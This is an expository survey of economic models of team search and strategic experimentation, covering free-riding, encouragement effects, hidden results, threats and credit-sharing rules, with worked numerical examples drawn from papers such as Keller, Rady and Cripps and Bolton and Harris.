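When partners have different costs, whether the one who stays should speed up or slow down depends on which partner it is. In the example, when the high-cost partner leaves, the low-cost partner should slow down from 1.58 to 1. If the low-cost partner left first, the high-cost partner should speed up from 0.63 to 1, but that order is never efficient.

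### The benefits a member ignores

In equilibrium, a member ignores two benefits that her search gives others. Searching harder lowers her current teammates' cost of covering a given distance. Staying longer also benefits anyone who will search on after she leaves, because she helps them cover part of the distance.

In the main text of the 2022 version, Cetemen and colleagues give both as reasons why efficient intensity is higher, but their appendix shows that the second affects only the decision to leave. Nobody discounts the future, so the time at which she leaves doesn't matter to those who continue. They care about the record and the gap at that moment, and her intensity affects neither.

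To see how the second benefit affects her departure, let k_i be her own cost per unit of ground, and let s be the amount by which her presence lowers the combined cost per unit of ground of those who will search on. If she is the only one to leave, the efficient drawdown is

1/(2(k_i − s)).

Left to herself, she would use 1/(2k_i). If s is larger than k_i, she should never leave the others to continue without her.

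In the example with costs of 20exp(σ²) and exp(σ²), k_i is 6.12 at the efficient intensities. The low-cost partner's cost per unit of ground is 2.46 in the pair and 2.72 alone, so the saving s is 0.26. The high-cost partner should leave at a gap of 0.085. She would leave at 0.082 if she ignored only her partner's saving, but in equilibrium she leaves at 0.030. Nearly all of the difference between 0.085 and 0.030 therefore comes from the intensities.

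### Fixing intensities in advance

If members could commit to a search intensity before they start, they could avoid much of the loss. Cetemen and colleagues consider two members with proportional costs. Each must keep the same intensity throughout, even after the other leaves, but can leave whenever she likes.

Suppose the two members fix their search intensity at the solo level. In one passage of the supplement, Cetemen and colleagues conclude that this makes both members less persistent and worse off, but that conclusion rests on the error mentioned earlier about which intensity is cheapest for the pair. The solo level is the cheapest, and a few pages later they find that it is the best common intensity to fix. It is also best for a member left to search alone, so the commitment does not hurt her after her partner leaves.

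Fixing intensities at the pair's equilibrium level is worse. Nothing changes while both members are searching, but a member whose partner has left can no longer speed up from 0.71 to 1. Covering a unit of ground then costs her 21 per cent more than it would at intensity 1, so she gives up sooner. If her costs are a fifth of her partner's, the option to continue alone is worth 0.015 to her when her partner leaves, instead of 0.053.

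Even the solo level does not make search fully efficient when costs differ. For partners with running costs of exp(σ²) and exp(σ²)/2, who stop together in every case, the expected payoffs are:

| Arrangement | Drawdown | Higher-cost partner | Lower-cost partner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.607 | 0.303 | 0.455 | 0.758 |
| Both fixed at 1, free to leave | 0.736 | 0.368 | 0.552 | 0.920 |
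| Both fixed at 1, efficient stopping | 0.981 | 0.327 | 0.654 | 0.981 |
| Efficient intensities and stopping | 1.020 | 0.452 | 0.568 | 1.020 |

Committing to search at an intensity of 1 secures more than 60 per cent of the possible gain. To obtain the rest, the partners must also stay longer and shift some of the work to the one with lower costs, who then searches at 1.12 while the other searches at 0.89.

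### What threats can and cannot do

Without a binding commitment, members might try to hold each other to the efficient plan through threats. A Markov equilibrium excludes such threats, so we now assume that members can respond to past behaviour.

Threats could deter much of the slacking. Two identical members with costs of exp(σ²) could agree to search at intensity 1 and to return permanently to the equilibrium intensity of 0.71 if either slows down. Just after a new record, that return would reduce a slacker's expected payoff from further search from 0.368 to 0.303, and she would have little time to gain from slacking if her partner reacted quickly. The threat weakens as the gap approaches 0.736 because the members have less to lose, and at a gap of 0.7 the option to continue is worth less than 0.001.

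The partner must be able to tell that she has slowed down. In the 2021 version, Cetemen and colleagues assume that members observe each other's search intensities. In a pair, each member could also work out the other's intensity from the path of results, since the results fluctuate more when total intensity is higher.

Leaving early is harder to deter because nobody can punish a member who has already left with her find. To isolate this problem, Cetemen and colleagues allow only one search intensity, so members choose only when to stop. If that intensity is 1 for the partners in the last table, the higher-cost partner prefers to leave at a gap of 0.736, although the efficient gap is 0.981, and she does nothing her partner could punish before then.

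Staying until 0.981 would lower her expected payoff by 0.041 and raise her partner's by 0.102, so the partner could compensate her for staying and still be better off.

Cetemen and colleagues wrote in 2021 as if members always wanted to leave too early in this situation, but in 2022 they said only that this happens "in some settings". The qualification is necessary because identical members who search at the efficient intensity also want to stop at the efficient point. Their only problem is slacking, and threats can address most of it.

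Even when members are unequal, the loss that threats cannot prevent may be small. If the partners in the table kept to intensities of 0.89 and 1.12 but were free to leave, the higher-cost partner would stop at 0.915 instead of 1.020, and the other would stop when she did. Their payoffs would total 1.009, about one per cent below the efficient sum.

In the slot-machine models, by contrast, a player who stops experimenting can still learn from the others' results and so still has something to lose. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) shows that threats can restore full efficiency in some of these models.

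## Learning whether a project is good when results are public

In the search model of Cetemen and colleagues, team members know the chances they face. But people who test a new drug or drill at an unexplored site don't know whether the project is good, and each failure makes it look worse.

Economists model this problem with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. The safe lever pays a known amount, and the risky one may be better or worse. In the version with several players, each has her own machine, and the risky levers are either all good or all bad. Each player sees everyone's results but receives only her own payoffs. Players experiment when they use the risky lever without knowing whether it is good.

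### One success proves the project good

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps 2004, published in 2005) analyses the simplest case. A bad project never succeeds, so a single success by anyone proves that the project is good. At each moment, a player divides her time between a safe option and the risky project. The safe option pays s per unit of time. A good project produces successes at random at an average rate of λ and pays an average of g per unit of time, where g is greater than s. The players discount the future at rate r.

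Let s = 1, g = 2 and λ = r = 1. At this discount rate, a payment of 1 per unit of time forever has a present value of 1. If p is the probability that the project is good, the risky option pays 2p per unit of time on average, which equals the safe payoff at p = 1/2. Below that, a player experiments only to learn, and gives up 1 − 2p per unit of time by doing so.

Suppose a player spends a short time dt on the project. If the project is good, she succeeds with probability dt, and if it is bad, she always fails. Let p be the players' belief that the project is good. By Bayes' rule, a failure multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by 1 − dt. Until someone succeeds, the odds therefore shrink exponentially with the total time the players have put in, regardless of who put it in. More generally, if a good project succeeds at rate λ per unit of effort and the players' combined effort is K, the belief falls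 at rate Kλp(1 − p) until someone succeeds, when it jumps to 1.

A lone player should give up when her belief p falls to a cut-off of 1/3. If she is about to stop, she loses (1 − 2p)dt by making one more short trial. The trial succeeds with probability p × dt, and she then earns 2 instead of 1 for ever, a gain of 1. If it fails, she stops as planned. She is therefore indifferent when 1 − 2p = p, which gives p = 1/3.

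If two players cooperate to maximise their combined payoff, a success is worth twice as much, because both of them switch to the good project. They should stop when 1 − 2p = 2p, at a belief of 1/4. For N cooperating players, Keller and colleagues give the cut-off as

μs/((μ + N)(g − s) + μs), where μ = r/λ.

With the numbers above, this is 1/(N + 2). It is efficient for everyone to experiment full-time above the cut-off and for nobody to experiment below it.

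A lone player who starts at a belief of 1/2 stops when her belief falls to 1/3, which takes 0.69 units of time without a success. A good project produces nothing in that time with probability 1/2, so she abandons half of all good projects. A cooperating pair stops after a combined 1.10 units without a success, and so abandons only a third of good projects.

### Why the players taper off

The efficient plan is not an equilibrium. Near a belief of 1/4, a trial is worth its cost only if one counts the benefit to both players, but the player who makes it bears the whole cost. She would do better to take the safe payoff and wait for her partner's results.

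The players also cannot both experiment full-time until the belief falls to the solo cut-off of 1/3. If one were sure to experiment forever, the other would stop at a belief of 0.4, because her partner would probably soon achieve any success she might have had, at no cost to her. But if both stopped at 0.4, each would want to continue alone.

Keller and colleagues find a single symmetric Markov equilibrium, in which both players' effort depends in the same way on the current belief. Both experiment full-time while optimistic, reduce their effort gradually as the belief falls, and stop at the solo cut-off.

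While a player divides her time between the options, she must be indifferent between them, so a unit of experimentation is worth exactly its cost, 1 − 2p, to her. Her own experiments then bring her no net gain. Her partner's are worth just as much to her and cost her nothing. If the partner spends a fraction k of her time on the project, the player's payoff u therefore exceeds the safe payoff by k(1 − 2p), which gives

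k = (u − 1)/(1 − 2p).

For the example, the payoff in this range is u = 3p − (1 − p)ln(2p/(1 − p)). Tapering begins at a belief of about 0.456, and the effort falls quickly after that:

| Belief | Share of her time each player spends on the project | Cooperating pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 79% | 100% |
| 0.40 | 14% | 100% |
| 0.35 | 0.6% | 100% |

Because effort shrinks so fast, the players' belief never falls all the way to 1/3. If they start at 1/2 and have no success, the pair takes about 4.5 units of time to reach a belief of 0.35, while a lone player takes 0.62. Over unlimited time, the pair puts in the same total effort as a lone player, 0.69 units, and also misses half of all good projects.

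A larger team does no better in this respect. The cut-off remains 1/3 for any number of players, and players start to reduce their effort earlier, at a belief of about 0.49 in a team of ten. In the range where players divide their time, each is indifferent only if the others' combined effort equals that of the one other player in a pair. At a belief of 0.40 that effort is 0.137, so total effort is 0.27 in a pair but only 0.15 in a team of ten.

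Each player still does better in a pair than alone, because the two share the costs and learn quickly while they are optimistic. But free-riding eliminates about two-thirds of what they could have gained by cooperating. Starting from a belief of 1/2, the expected payoff is 1.125 for a player alone, 1.147 for each member of the pair in the symmetric equilibrium, and 1.192 for each member of a cooperating pair.

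### Taking turns

The players can also take turns, with one experimenting full-time while the other watches. In the simplest such equilibrium, both experiment until the belief falls to 0.458. One then continues alone until it reaches 0.436, when the other takes over and works alone until it reaches 1/3.

In the discussion-paper version of *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003) explain why Ann works first. In the last stretch, Beth will do all the work and Ann will learn from the results. Beth is therefore in no hurry to get there, while Ann is willing to experiment to bring it closer. The paper also shows that Beth could not do all the solo work herself. If she did, Ann would have so much to look forward to that, at somewhat higher beliefs, she would experiment whatever Beth did, and Beth would leave the work to her.

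Taking turns is faster than tapering, and the pair finishes in 0.61 units of time if no success comes. Starting from 1/2, Ann expects a payoff of 1.190, almost as much as under full cooperation, and Beth expects 1.143, slightly less than in the symmetric equilibrium. The more evenly the players share the solo work, the longer both are willing to experiment at the same time, and the higher their combined payoff.

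But they still stop at 1/3. If each player changes roles only a finite number of times, somebody must make the last trial. She knows nobody will make another after her, so she decides as she would alone.

Keller and colleagues do find equilibria in which experimentation continues at beliefs below 1/3. The players take turns experimenting and switch after smaller and smaller falls in the belief, infinitely many times within a finite time, so neither is ever the last to experiment. If a player skipped her turn, the belief would not change and her partner would not take over. The pair can get as close as they like to the efficient cut-off of 1/4, though at half the efficient speed. Hörner and colleagues regard this construction as a quirk of continuous time, and it has no counterpart when players can change their actions only at fixed intervals, however short.

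### What encouragement requires

In this literature, players encourage each other if at least one of them keeps experimenting at a belief where she would have given up alone. When successes are conclusive and the number of turns is finite, no player keeps experimenting at such a belief.

At the solo cut-off, one more trial is worth exactly as much to a player with a partner as to a player alone. If the trial fails, everyone becomes a little more pessimistic and nobody experiments again. If it succeeds, her partner takes up the project at once, but by then she already knows that the project is good, and she doesn't share in what her partner earns from it.

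From this, Keller and colleagues conclude that encouragement rests on two conditions:

- A player's trial today must make the others more likely to experiment later.
- Their later experiments must be of value to her.

Both are about the future. A partner who already experiments full-time and will continue whatever happens gives a player no reason to experiment more. Her results only make the player's own trials less necessary.

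A more informative success can therefore produce less encouragement. A success that proves the project is good fully persuades the partner, but her further work then can't teach the player who succeeded anything more about its quality. For encouragement to occur, a success must persuade the others to resume work while leaving some doubt about whether the project is good.

### Noisy payoffs

The effect first appeared in Bolton and Harris's *Strategic Experimentation* (1999), which models players who never learn for certain whether a project is good. The risky option pays a continuous stream with random noise, and its average is higher if the project is good. The players can infer the project's quality only from this average, and they continually revise their beliefs up or down by tiny amounts.

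Suppose a player experiments when the belief that the project is good is slightly too low for a lone player to do so. A run of good payoffs would make her partner more optimistic too, and the partner would experiment more. Since neither would yet be certain whether the project is good, the partner's results would help her decide whether to continue. Bolton and Harris explain that by experimenting now, she brings forward the time when the others' information becomes available.

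Hörner and colleagues set out a general model that covers both this case and the conclusive one, so the two can be compared numerically. Suppose the safe payoff is still 1, and the risky option pays 2 on average if it is good and 0 if it is bad. The speed of learning depends on the squared difference between those averages divided by the variance of the noise per unit of time. If this ratio equals the discount rate, a lone player stops when the probability that the option is good falls to 1/3, as before.

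| Cut-off belief | Conclusive success | Noisy payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| One player alone | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pair, symmetric equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.317 |
| Pair, cooperating | 0.250 | 0.276 |

With noisy payoffs, the pair continues somewhat longer than a lone player but stops well before it should. The players still free-ride, and they start to reduce their effort at a belief of about 0.45, almost the same point as in the conclusive case. Encouragement makes them stop later, but their effort before then is still too low.

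Hörner and colleagues give an example with five players in which payoffs are noisy and both good and bad projects can occasionally produce large successes. A lone player stops when the believed probability that the project is good falls to 0.45. In the symmetric equilibrium, the five players stop at 0.40, though they should continue until 0.27. They start to reduce their effort at 0.53, when a lone player would still be searching.

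Encouragement in the noisy model also depends on impatience. In a later paper, Bolton and Harris studied the limit in which players do not discount the future, where the effect disappears. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, explain that a player's best choice in that limit does not depend on the future payoffs she expects, so what her partners may do later cannot influence her.

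### Successes that do not settle the question

Keller and Rady return to the model with separate successes but let a bad project also succeed, less often. If a good project succeeds at rate λ₁ and a bad one at rate λ₀, a success multiplies the odds that the project is good by λ₁/λ₀. Between successes, the belief falls gradually, as before.

In their numerical example, the safe option pays 1.5, the discount rate is 1, and each success is worth 2. Successes come at a rate of 1.5 if the project is good and 0.5 if it is bad, so the risky option pays either 3 or 1 on average. A success triples the odds that the project is good, so if the players were about to give up at a belief of 0.16, a success would raise it to 0.36. The risky option pays more than the safe one at any belief above 0.25, so both players would go back to it.

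After one success, the players would still not be sure the project is good, and each would go on learning from the other. At the belief where a lone player would stop, a success is therefore worth about 7 per cent more to a member of the pair than to the lone player, which keeps the pair experimenting a little longer. By Keller and Rady's formulas, a lone player gives up when her belief falls to 0.162, a pair in the symmetric equilibrium at 0.159, and a cooperating pair at 0.128. The effect is very small here because after one success the players are already fairly confident and have little left to learn from each other.

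Bolton and Harris established encouragement only for the symmetric equilibrium. Keller and Rady prove that it occurs in every Markov equilibrium when successes are inconclusive. Suppose instead that all players stopped at the solo cut-off. A player who made one more trial there would give up as much as a lone player would, and a failure would do her no more harm, so she would be willing to stop only if a success were worth no more to her than to a lone player. But after a success the others would experiment too, and their results would make her better off than a lone player with the same belief. She would therefore want to make the trial, which contradicts the assumption that everybody stops.

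Taking turns also works better when successes are inconclusive. With conclusive successes and a finite number of turns, the last person to experiment is always worse off than in the symmetric equilibrium when the belief is close to the cut-off, because she works alone for no extra reward. With inconclusive successes, the players keep experimenting past the point where they would have stopped in the symmetric equilibrium. Keller and Rady show that if the players swap roles often enough, even the last to experiment is better off than in the symmetric equilibrium.

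One could try to strengthen the effect by letting the last experimenter free-ride more after a success, which makes her willing to persist at lower beliefs. However, another player must then experiment more after a success, and that player joins in later. In Keller and Rady's calculations, average payoffs rise when the players are pessimistic and fall when they are optimistic. The belief at which all experimentation stops moves only about a fifth as much as the beliefs at which the players join in. Keller and Rady conjecture that no equilibrium is best at every belief.

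All of this assumes that every player sees everyone's results. If results are hidden, a player can learn about her colleagues' results only from whether they keep working, which changes the players' incentives.

### Encouragement in learning and in team search

Cetemen and colleagues called the encouragement effect in their 2021 paper "reminiscent" of the one in these models. In both, a person's colleagues lead her to continue longer, but for quite different reasons.

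A member of a search team keeps searching because her colleagues reduce the effort she needs to cover each unit of ground. This encouragement does not depend on her influencing them, so it would be just as strong if they had fixed their search intensities in advance. A bandit player is encouraged only by the chance that her results will change what the others do.

The search and bandit models differ in how a player responds to a partner who will keep working regardless of the results. In the search model, she accepts a larger fall before she stops. In the bandit model, she gives up sooner. With conclusive successes, she stops at a belief of 0.40 instead of 0.33. With noisy payoffs, where encouragement does exist, she stops even earlier, at 0.43.

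The difference arises because a bandit player can still benefit from her partner's work after she stops. When she returns to the safe option, she still sees her partner's results and can come back to the project if they are good. A member of a search team benefits from her colleagues' later work only if she stays and pays her running cost, so she can free-ride by working less hard but not by leaving.

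Discounting also matters differently in the two models. Encouragement disappears from Bolton and Harris's model when players become perfectly patient, but is large in the search model, where nobody discounts the future. In the pair with costs of exp(σ²), encouragement closes about three-quarters of the gap between the solo and efficient drawdowns. In the noisy bandit example, it closes less than a third of the gap between the solo and efficient cut-offs. These are single examples, but they suggest that a colleague's help is worth much more when it doesn't depend on persuading her first.

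In the literature review of the 2022 version, Cetemen and colleagues use "encouragement effect" only in the bandit sense, to mean the prospect that others will experiment in the future. The two senses of the term call for different remedies, so a reader needs to know which one an author means. A promise from colleagues to keep working strengthens encouragement in a search team, but it invites free-riding among people who are learning whether a project is good. A promise to return to work if there is good news would encourage them more.

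The models also predict different observable behavior. A search team works at a steady pace through good and bad results and then stops, or slows down when someone leaves. Players in the symmetric bandit equilibrium slow down as failures accumulate and speed up after a success. But a steady pace alone doesn't rule out learning, because bandit players who take turns also work at a constant rate for long stretches. Stronger evidence of learning would be people who had stopped coming back after a colleague's success. In the bandit models with inconclusive news, they do so whenever one of them is still experimenting, but in the search model people who leave never return.

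## When learning teams experiment enough or too much

Players in a bandit problem who see each other's results experiment too little. They experiment more, and sometimes too much, if results are hidden, if one player knows more than the other, if players can punish a colleague for stopping, or if they divide the rewards differently.

### Hiding a failure

Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, study two players, here called Ann and Beth, who see each other's choices but not each other's results. In each period, first Ann and then Beth chooses either a safe option that pays nothing or a costly trial of the project. As in the simplest bandit model, one success proves that the project is good, and a player who has had one keeps using the project forever.

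Suppose that a trial costs 1 and that a good project pays 4 half the time, for an average profit of 1 per period. A payoff that comes one period later is worth half as much. Once a player finds out that the project is good, her profits from the next period onwards are worth 1 in total. If she believes that the project is good with probability p, a trial immediately earns her 2p − 1 on average and succeeds with probability p/2. A player working alone makes a last trial if 2p − 1 + p/2 is at least zero, so she stops when her belief falls below 0.40.

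When results are hidden, Ann can gain by pretending to have had a success. Suppose her trials have failed and Beth has just gone back to the safe option, so Ann knows that Beth's trials failed too. Beth expects Ann to stop unless she has had a success. If Ann makes another trial, Beth concludes that the project is good and tries it as well. Ann then stops. Beth realises that Ann misled her, and she stops too unless her own trial has succeeded. Ann therefore learns the results of two trials after making only one of them herself.

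Beth's trial helps Ann only if the project is good, Ann's trial fails and Beth's succeeds, which has probability p/4. Ann finds out a period late, so the benefit to her is p/8. This benefit, added to the value of her own trial, lowers her cut-off from 0.40 to 0.381, which Renault and colleagues call the encouragement cut-off. As in Bolton and Harris's model, a player experiments now to make her partner experiment later, but here she encourages her partner by faking a success.

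Beth understands this, so such bluffs cannot keep working in equilibrium. Players who do not randomise also cannot plan to give up at a belief between 0.381 and 0.40, because one of them would then bluff. They must therefore continue until none of them would gain by bluffing.

Hidden results also prolong experimentation because a player who sees her partner persist cannot rule out that the partner has succeeded, so she stays more optimistic than if she saw the partner's failures. Renault and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium, the players make at least as many trials as they would with public results. They also prove that if the project is bad, experimentation eventually ends, because each player comes to expect the other to continue whatever happens and then learns only from her own failures.

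### How much is too much

If Ann and Beth start at a belief of 1/2 and results are public, one failed trial lowers their belief to 1/3 and both stop. If results are hidden, Beth does not see Ann's failure, so she still believes 1/2 when her turn comes. She knows that Ann's next move will reveal Ann's result, so her own trial will matter only if Ann has failed. The trial is still worth making because, at a belief of 1/2, she loses nothing on average by trying. If both trials fail, Ann stops, and then Beth does too.

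Two trials are efficient here because the efficient cut-off is 0.312. But if the starting belief is 0.46, one trial is efficient and the players still make two.

Let N be the efficient number of trials when all of them fail. Renault and colleagues show that if the starting belief is above the solo cut-off and neither player randomises, the pair makes at least N − 2 trials and at most 2N. The upper limit holds because nobody experiments below the encouragement cut-off, and a player's own failures push her belief below it after at most N trials. The lower limit holds because the encouragement cut-off is less than two failures above the efficient one.

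Renault and colleagues conclude that there is no significant under-experimentation. In an earlier draft, *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) went further and said that there is at least as much experimentation as is efficient. A shortfall of two trials hardly matters if the efficient number is fifty, but if it is three, the limits allow anything from one trial to six.

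The limits also depend on how players interpret each other's choices. Renault and colleagues require what they call reasonable beliefs. A player who sees her teammate return to the safe option must conclude that all the teammate's trials have failed, because nobody would abandon a project she knew to be good. With this requirement, an equilibrium without randomisation does not always exist. For very patient players, it can fail to exist unless a good project succeeds in almost every trial. In one case they work out, the players randomise and make one, two or three trials. Two would be efficient, and the players would make one if results were public.

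More experimentation does not necessarily make the players better off. In the example that starts at 1/2, Ann expects a payoff of 0.31 and Beth 0.38 when results are hidden. If results were public and Ann made the only trial, she would expect 0.25 and Beth 0.50. Hiding the results raises the number of trials to the efficient level but lowers the combined payoff, because Beth has to choose before she knows whether Ann has succeeded.

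### Agreeing to keep quiet

In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2012) study two players who move at the same time in separate periods. The players can communicate openly before each move by sending each other free messages that nobody can verify. The model uses separate periods because players who could switch between options as fast as they liked could use the switches as a code to tell each other their results.

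Honesty is easy to sustain in their equilibria. A player who has succeeded has nothing more to learn, so she doesn't mind telling the truth. A player who falsely claims a success makes her partner use the project forever, regardless of the partner's own results, so she can learn nothing more from watching the partner. Players who announce every result truthfully can therefore reproduce any equilibrium of the game with public results.

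They can often do better by postponing the announcements. Both can agree to work without communicating until the time when a planner who had seen only failures would stop, and then say whether they have succeeded. Until then, each player learns only from her own trials, so her belief falls half as fast as the planner's would. If she starts optimistic enough, the project's expected payoff stays at least as high as the safe option's, and she has no reason to shirk. The silence does no harm, because both players would be working anyway.

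In the previous section's example with conclusive successes, the project pays as much as the safe option at a belief of 1/2, and a pair should stop at 1/4. If the players start at 3/4 and work in silence for 1.10 units of time without success, each player's own belief falls to 1/2. The belief of somebody who had seen both players' failures would then be 1/4. The agreement is therefore efficient and self-enforcing for any starting belief of at least 3/4. Larger teams need less initial optimism because they reach the efficient stopping point sooner. By the same calculation, ten players need a starting belief of at least 0.57.

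Heidhues and colleagues use another construction for less optimistic players. If a player takes a break when she should be working, her partner concludes that she has already succeeded, and from then on uses the project regardless of results. She can then no longer learn from her partner, and this punishment is severe enough to deter her from taking the break. If the periods are short enough, this construction achieves the efficient outcome from any starting belief above the efficient cut-off.

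This inference is odd, however, since a player who had succeeded would have no reason to take a break. Heidhues and colleagues acknowledge that such beliefs may not be fully convincing, and the agreement to keep silent does not use them. But Renault and colleagues point out that even under that agreement, a player who has heard of a success goes on believing in it after the player who announced it returns to the safe option. The honesty of the messages depends on this. If she changed her mind on seeing the other player stop, he could falsely announce a success, get her to run a trial without running one himself, and learn the result from her next move.

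### When one player knows more

Dong (2016), in *Strategic Experimentation with Asymmetric Information*, returns to public results but gives one player a private hint at the start about whether the project is good. The hint is more likely to be discouraging if the project is bad. The other player gets no hint and can only watch how hard the informed player works.

As failures accumulate, an informed player with an encouraging hint keeps working full-time. One with a discouraging hint is tempted to stop, but stopping would reveal what she knows, and her partner would stop too. In the equilibrium that Dong constructs, she chooses at random when to give up. The longer she carries on, the more likely her partner thinks it is that her hint was encouraging. This offsets the bad news from the failed trials, so her partner remains willing to work. Dong calls this mutual encouragement, because the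 partner's work also gives the informed player a reason to carry on.

The partner's effort even has to increase as the prospects get worse. Take the numbers from the previous section again, and let q be the belief of an informed player whose hint was discouraging. She gives up 1 − 2q per unit of time by working on the project. If her partner spends a share e of her time on it, one of them succeeds at an expected rate of q(1 + e), and a success is worth 1 to her. She is indifferent between continuing and stopping if

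e = 1/q − 3.

At q = 1/3, where she would stop if alone, e is zero. It rises to 0.33 at q = 0.30 and to 1 at q = 1/4. At that point the partner cannot work any harder, and an informed player with a discouraging hint is certain to stop. She may therefore continue until the belief at which a cooperating pair would give up, but no further.

Dong proves that this equilibrium exists if the hint is informative enough and discouraging hints are common. If discouraging hints were rare, the partner would remain confident without any reassurance. With the same numbers, the odds that the project is good must be about 2.5 times as high after an encouraging hint as after a discouraging one. Even a good project must produce a discouraging hint at least 80 per cent of the time, so the mechanism suits an expert who is rarely enthusiastic.

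It also does little for projects with encouraging hints. Once the partner is sure that the hint was encouraging, the two play the usual symmetric equilibrium, in which they taper their effort and stop early. Before that, the informed player loses because her partner is not yet convinced and works less than full-time. This loss is small if the hint is precise enough, because she is then so confident that she has little to learn from her partner. Dong shows that, in this case, somebody who holds such information and wants to maximise the players' combined payoff should give it to only one of them.

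### Threatening to stop

In the equilibria of the previous section, players respond only to the current belief about the project. Hörner and colleagues also let them respond to past actions. Everyone is supposed to experiment full-time until the belief falls to some cut-off, and if anyone skips a turn, the others stop experimenting. This threat deters skipping because a player who stops still wants to see the others' results.

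The threat produces efficient experimentation only if it works just above the efficient cut-off, where the temptation to skip is strongest. In the previous section's example with noisy payoffs, a pair should stop at a belief of 0.276 and a lone player stops at 0.333. Suppose the belief is 0.28 and Ann skips her turn. Beth's trial during that turn can move the belief only slightly, so it almost certainly stays below 0.333. In that range, neither player wants to experiment if the other does not, so Beth has no reason to relent, and Ann's best response is to stop too. Skipping one trial would therefore end all experimentation, so Ann compares the cost of her own trial with the value of everybody's, as a planner would.

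The size of the punishment matters as well as its credibility. What Ann saves by skipping is proportional to the length of a turn. With noisy payoffs, the typical movement in the belief is proportional only to the square root of that length. If turns become a hundred times shorter, the saving shrinks by a factor of a hundred, but the belief still moves by a tenth as much as before. The chance of encouraging news, which Ann forfeits, is thus worth more than the saving once turns are short enough. Hörner and colleagues prove that whenever noisy payoffs of this kind carry information about the project, the players can get as close as they like to the efficient outcome by reacting fast enough. (Mathematicians call the continuous noise a diffusion component.)

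At higher beliefs, the players must not experiment during a punishment, even though each would like to try the project. Their compensation is that the punishment ends at a random moment, but it continues if somebody experiments too soon. The punishment cannot make a player worse off than she would be alone, since she can always experiment by herself.

If learning comes only from conclusive successes, the threat does not deter skipping near the cut-off. After a failure everyone is about to stop anyway, and after a success everyone uses the project for ever. Ann is therefore treated the same whether or not she has skipped a turn, and nobody experiments below the solo cut-off of 1/3.

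Threats still help at higher beliefs, where they prevent the players from gradually cutting back on experimentation. In the example with conclusive successes, two players who experiment full-time as their belief falls from 1/2 to 1/3 each expect a payoff of 1.177. They achieve about three-quarters of the possible gain from cooperating, compared with a third in the symmetric equilibrium.

When successes are informative but not conclusive, efficiency depends on how far a single success raises the players' belief that the project is good. If a success moves the belief from the efficient cut-off to a level at or below the solo cut-off, the players can still carry out the punishment, and the efficient outcome is possible. If the belief rises above the solo cut-off, a player who skipped her turn would resume work, which weakens the threat. A pair cannot reach the efficient outcome if a bad project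 succeeds at most half as often as a good one. Larger teams can reach it with a greater difference between the two success rates.

Hörner and colleagues give an example with five players where a good project succeeds five times as often as a bad one. The players should stop when their belief that the project is good falls to 0.27, but a lone player stops at 0.455. The symmetric equilibrium is barely better, at 0.450, and the best threats lower the cut-off to 0.399. If the payoffs also contain a little informative noise, threats can lower it to 0.27. The noise makes this difference even though it carries very little information, because the result describes a limit in which players react ever faster. With reaction times of days or weeks, a small movement in the belief is hard to distinguish from a jump, and such a weak signal would probably change little.

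### Sharing the credit

Conclusive successes make threats ineffective, but the players can still agree in advance how to divide the rewards. In *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, Wu (2024) considers researchers whose project ends with the first breakthrough. The researcher who makes the breakthrough, called the winner, may receive more than the others.

Suppose two researchers each earn 1 per unit of time from ordinary work, which they give up while doing research. A breakthrough would raise their combined income from 2 to 6 forever. As before, the discount rate is 1, and a good project succeeds at a rate of 1 per unit of effort. If they believe the project is good with probability p, a short spell of research costs 1 per unit of time and brings the pair a gain worth 4 with probability p per unit of time. They should continue until p falls to 1/4.

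Each researcher compares the same cost with what she herself would gain by making the breakthrough. By Wu's formulas, the division of the new income has these effects:

| Winner's income | Other researcher's income | Winner's gain over ordinary work | Belief at which research stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | between 0.17 and 0.20 |

With an equal split, each researcher would like the other to do the research, so they give up on projects they should pursue. If the winner takes everything, a researcher whose colleague succeeds loses her ordinary income, so both keep working on projects they should abandon. The efficient division gives the winner 5 and leaves the other researcher with the 1 she was earning before. The winner's private gain, 5 − 1, then equals the pair's gain, 6 − 2, because the other researcher neither gains nor loses.

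Wu proves that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. If π_s is the income from ordinary work, π_l the later income of a researcher who did not make the breakthrough, R_l any lump sum she receives and r the discount rate, experimentation is efficient only if

π_l + rR_l = π_s.

The condition does not include the number of researchers or the success rate. It also applies when researchers cannot see each other's effort, and when it holds, the efficient outcome is the only equilibrium.

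Who should compensate whom depends on whether a breakthrough helps or hurts the others. In the previous section's example with conclusive successes, a player's income rises from 1 to 2 when her partner succeeds. If she had to pay the partner a lump sum of 1, the cut-off for both would fall from 1/3 to the efficient 1/4. Wu describes fishermen, unsure whether a lake has any fish, who could achieve this with a betting pool for the first catch. If a new drug instead reduces rival firms' profits, the firm that develops it should compensate them.

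Researchers may not know who made the breakthrough, or may think it improper for one of them to claim it. Wu shows that they can then divide part of the reward according to how hard each was working at the moment of the breakthrough. In the example, each would receive 1 regardless of effort, and they would share the other 4 in proportion to their effort. Both work full-time in equilibrium, so each receives 3, the same as under an equal split. But a researcher who was doing nothing at that moment would receive only 1, which is enough to prevent free-riding.

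The scheme requires an enforceable agreement and a good estimate of what each researcher could earn elsewhere. It can still work when researchers have different amounts of time to give, if each is guaranteed what her own time would have earned. It fails if some researchers are more productive than others, because they should then stop experimenting at different beliefs, and a bonus set correctly for the most productive researcher gives the others the wrong incentive.

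## Delay in joint projects, and stopping by vote

In the search model of Cetemen and colleagues, team members free-ride by searching less intensely. If one person must do a whole task and bear the burden alone, team members free-ride by waiting for somebody else to do it.

### Waiting for a partner to pay

In *Collaborative Search for a Public Good*, Titova (2021) studies two people who examine a set of boxes, which might stand for job candidates or research ideas. Each box holds an uncertain reward. At every stage, one of them, picked at random, can open a box, do nothing or propose to end the search. Whoever opens a box pays the whole cost, and both see the contents one period later. The search ends when both agree to stop or no boxes remain. Each then receives the best reward found.

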